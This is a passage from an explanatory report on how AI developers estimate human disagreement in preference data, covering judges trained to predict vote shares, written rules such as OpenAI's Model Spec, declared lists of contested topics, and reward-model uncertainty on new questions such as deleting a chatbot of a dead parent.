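Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse on these divided items than ordinary chat models. In a sample of cases the researchers read, the models' reasoning usually relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Asking a model directly for the share also worked better than running it ten times and counting its answers, so repeated runs are a poor way to estimate how annotators would split. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

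*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that most models changed their labels more often between differently worded prompts when human coders disagreed about the text. Mistral's model did the opposite. This variation might help a developer find texts worth showing to people, but it doesn't measure how many people would choose each label.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges specifically to predict vote shares. Their most successful method shows the judge a pair with a single vote, asks for the probability, p, that the second answer is better, and gives this reward:

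reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the vote went to the second answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the true vote share. If 55% of votes go to the second answer, a judge that predicts 0.55 gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that predicts 1 gets 0.55. The reward therefore favors reporting a close vote as close, even though the judge is given only one vote per pair.

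Li and colleagues compared predictions with the result of ten votes on each of 1,000 new pairs. These are the typical misses, calculated as the square root of the average squared error:

| Judge | Best untrained version | Untrained, with confidence rescaled | Trained with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 33 points | 29 points | 28 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 40 points | 34 points | 30 points |

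Training helped both judges, but for Gemma, making an untrained judge less confident helped nearly as much. The reward method used one vote on each of 50,000 prompts, and it beat ordinary training on ten votes for each of 5,000 prompts. This is more evidence that a fixed number of votes is more useful when developers spread them over many pairs.

However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, supplied all of these votes, each time playing a randomly chosen persona. The judges therefore learned to predict how Gemini's simulated people differ, and any camp that Gemini fails to simulate is missing from the targets. In a test on human labels, with three annotators per pair, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Because the test measured only agreement with the majority, it doesn't show whether the predicted shares match people's.

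### Written rules and declared lists

An AI judge can also apply written rules, such as one to prefer the answer that better respects people's choices about their own lives. Under that rule, the judge would almost always favour the answer that leans towards allowing assisted dying, because whoever wrote the rule had already decided the question. If the judge's choices did vary, that would show only that the rule was ambiguous.

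*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes one response, Collective Constitutional AI, which drew its principles from public deliberation. This gives more people a say, but they disagree while choosing the principles, and the labels still don't record that disagreement. General principles are also an imperfect guide to particular judgements. PRISM's participants first stated how important qualities such as factual accuracy were to them, and these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

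Developers also write rules for the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and in October 2026 it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised them around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes following relevant social norms. Human agency supports presenting both positions on assisted dying, but care is less helpful because different groups have different norms on a contested question.

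The reorganisation doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's general approach. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that an earlier version had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October text "philosophically and practically similar" to the version before it. He criticised many of the new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which contested questions often are.

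A developer could use principles like these to list topics on which the assistant should present several positions. The list doesn't depend on votes, so a narrow pool can't hide a topic the developer knows about. The developer can also leave out disputes that rest on false beliefs, which vote shares can't distinguish from disputes about values. But the list covers only topics the developer thought of, and it reflects the developer's view of what reasonable people disagree about. It is also coarse, because a topic like assisted dying includes both the factual question of which countries allow it and the contested question of whether a country should.

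A list of contested questions recovered from annotators' votes has nearly the opposite weaknesses. It can reveal disputes that nobody at the company expected and show how evenly people are split. But it misses any contested question that the annotator pool agrees on, and in ordinary preference data it would be mostly pairs of responses that differ in length or layout.

Developers can use each list to check the other. If annotators vote almost unanimously on a topic on the declared list of contested questions, either the list is wrong or the pool is too narrow. Votes from people outside the pool could show which.

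### Questions that nobody has voted on

Some questions are missing from the data because they are new. For example, a user might ask whether relatives may delete a chatbot modelled on a dead parent, when no annotator has compared answers to anything similar. A reward model could lack the data to predict how people would vote, or it could correctly predict that they would split. More votes reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing data, which statisticians call epistemic. The split remains however much data there is, and appears in a model as aleatoric uncertainty.

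A developer can estimate the effect of limited data by training several copies of a reward model, each with a different random starting point or sample of the votes. The equation that separated differences between annotators from doubt about each one also works with copies of the model in place of annotators. The variance of the copies' predictions measures how much those predictions differ, and the average of p(1 − p), where p is the vote share a copy predicts, measures how evenly the copies predict the votes will split. The table gives invented values for four questions. The new but easy question is whether to dry out a newly launched type of battery in an oven, which everyone would advise against.

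| Question | Copies' predictions | Disagreement among copies | Average predicted split | Predictions after many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and settled | all 98% | 0 | 0.02 | all 98% |
| Familiar and contested (assisted dying) | all 55% | 0 | 0.25 | all 55% |
| New but easy (the battery) | half 95%, half 35% | 0.09 | 0.14 | all 98% |
| New and contested (the chatbot) | half 95%, half 35% | 0.09 | 0.14 | all 55% |

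Disagreement among the copies is therefore a poor way to detect contested questions. It is zero for assisted dying because the copies were trained on enough votes that they all predict a split. For the two new questions, it correctly shows that there is little data, but the predictions don't show which one is contested until people vote.

At best, a distributional reward model, which learns a range of scores for each answer, would give narrow ranges to answers on the settled question and a wide range to at least one answer on assisted dying. But on a new question, the width depends on which training questions the model treats as similar. The ranges for the chatbot question will be narrow if the model treats it like a request to delete a file, but may be wide if it treats it like a question about death and family. The battery question could also get wide ranges if its wording resembles past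 disputes about safety.

The copies can also agree because they share a mistake. They usually start from the same language model and learn from the same pool, so they might all treat the chatbot question as a request to delete a file and predict a 98% vote. Both measures would then make the question look settled.

Confidence in an answer is separate from either of these. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority's label with complete confidence is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who chose the other label.

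Experiments on unfamiliar questions give mixed results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to predict how Americans had answered multiple-choice opinion questions. On new questions from the same surveys, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.13, down from 0.22 before this training. More than half of this improvement may have come from less extreme predictions, since adjusting the original model's confidence by one fixed factor reduced the distance to 0.17.

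Those new questions covered the same broad subjects as the training questions. When Jo tested other topics, success depended on how closely they were related to the training topic. Politics and trust in institutions, for example, are closely related. In another experiment with open-ended game-show questions, training improved predictions by 14 percentage points on the training questions but only 7 on new ones. All of these tests used survey or game-show answers, and people may disagree in different ways when they compare two replies from an assistant.

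The prediction that people will split over the chatbot question is therefore extrapolated from earlier disputes, on the assumption that the new question divides people along the same lines and that the users who ask it resemble the annotators who voted before.

The question may also be new to the annotators. If they split evenly when first asked about deleting the chatbot, they might hold firm opposing views, or they might be making up their minds on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues expect with novel scenarios. Firm views might form later, after the question has affected real families, so a developer would need to ask again after some time.

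Disagreement among the copies can still help a developer decide which questions to buy votes on first. The copies can share a mistake, so the developer should also spend some of the budget on new questions where the copies agree.
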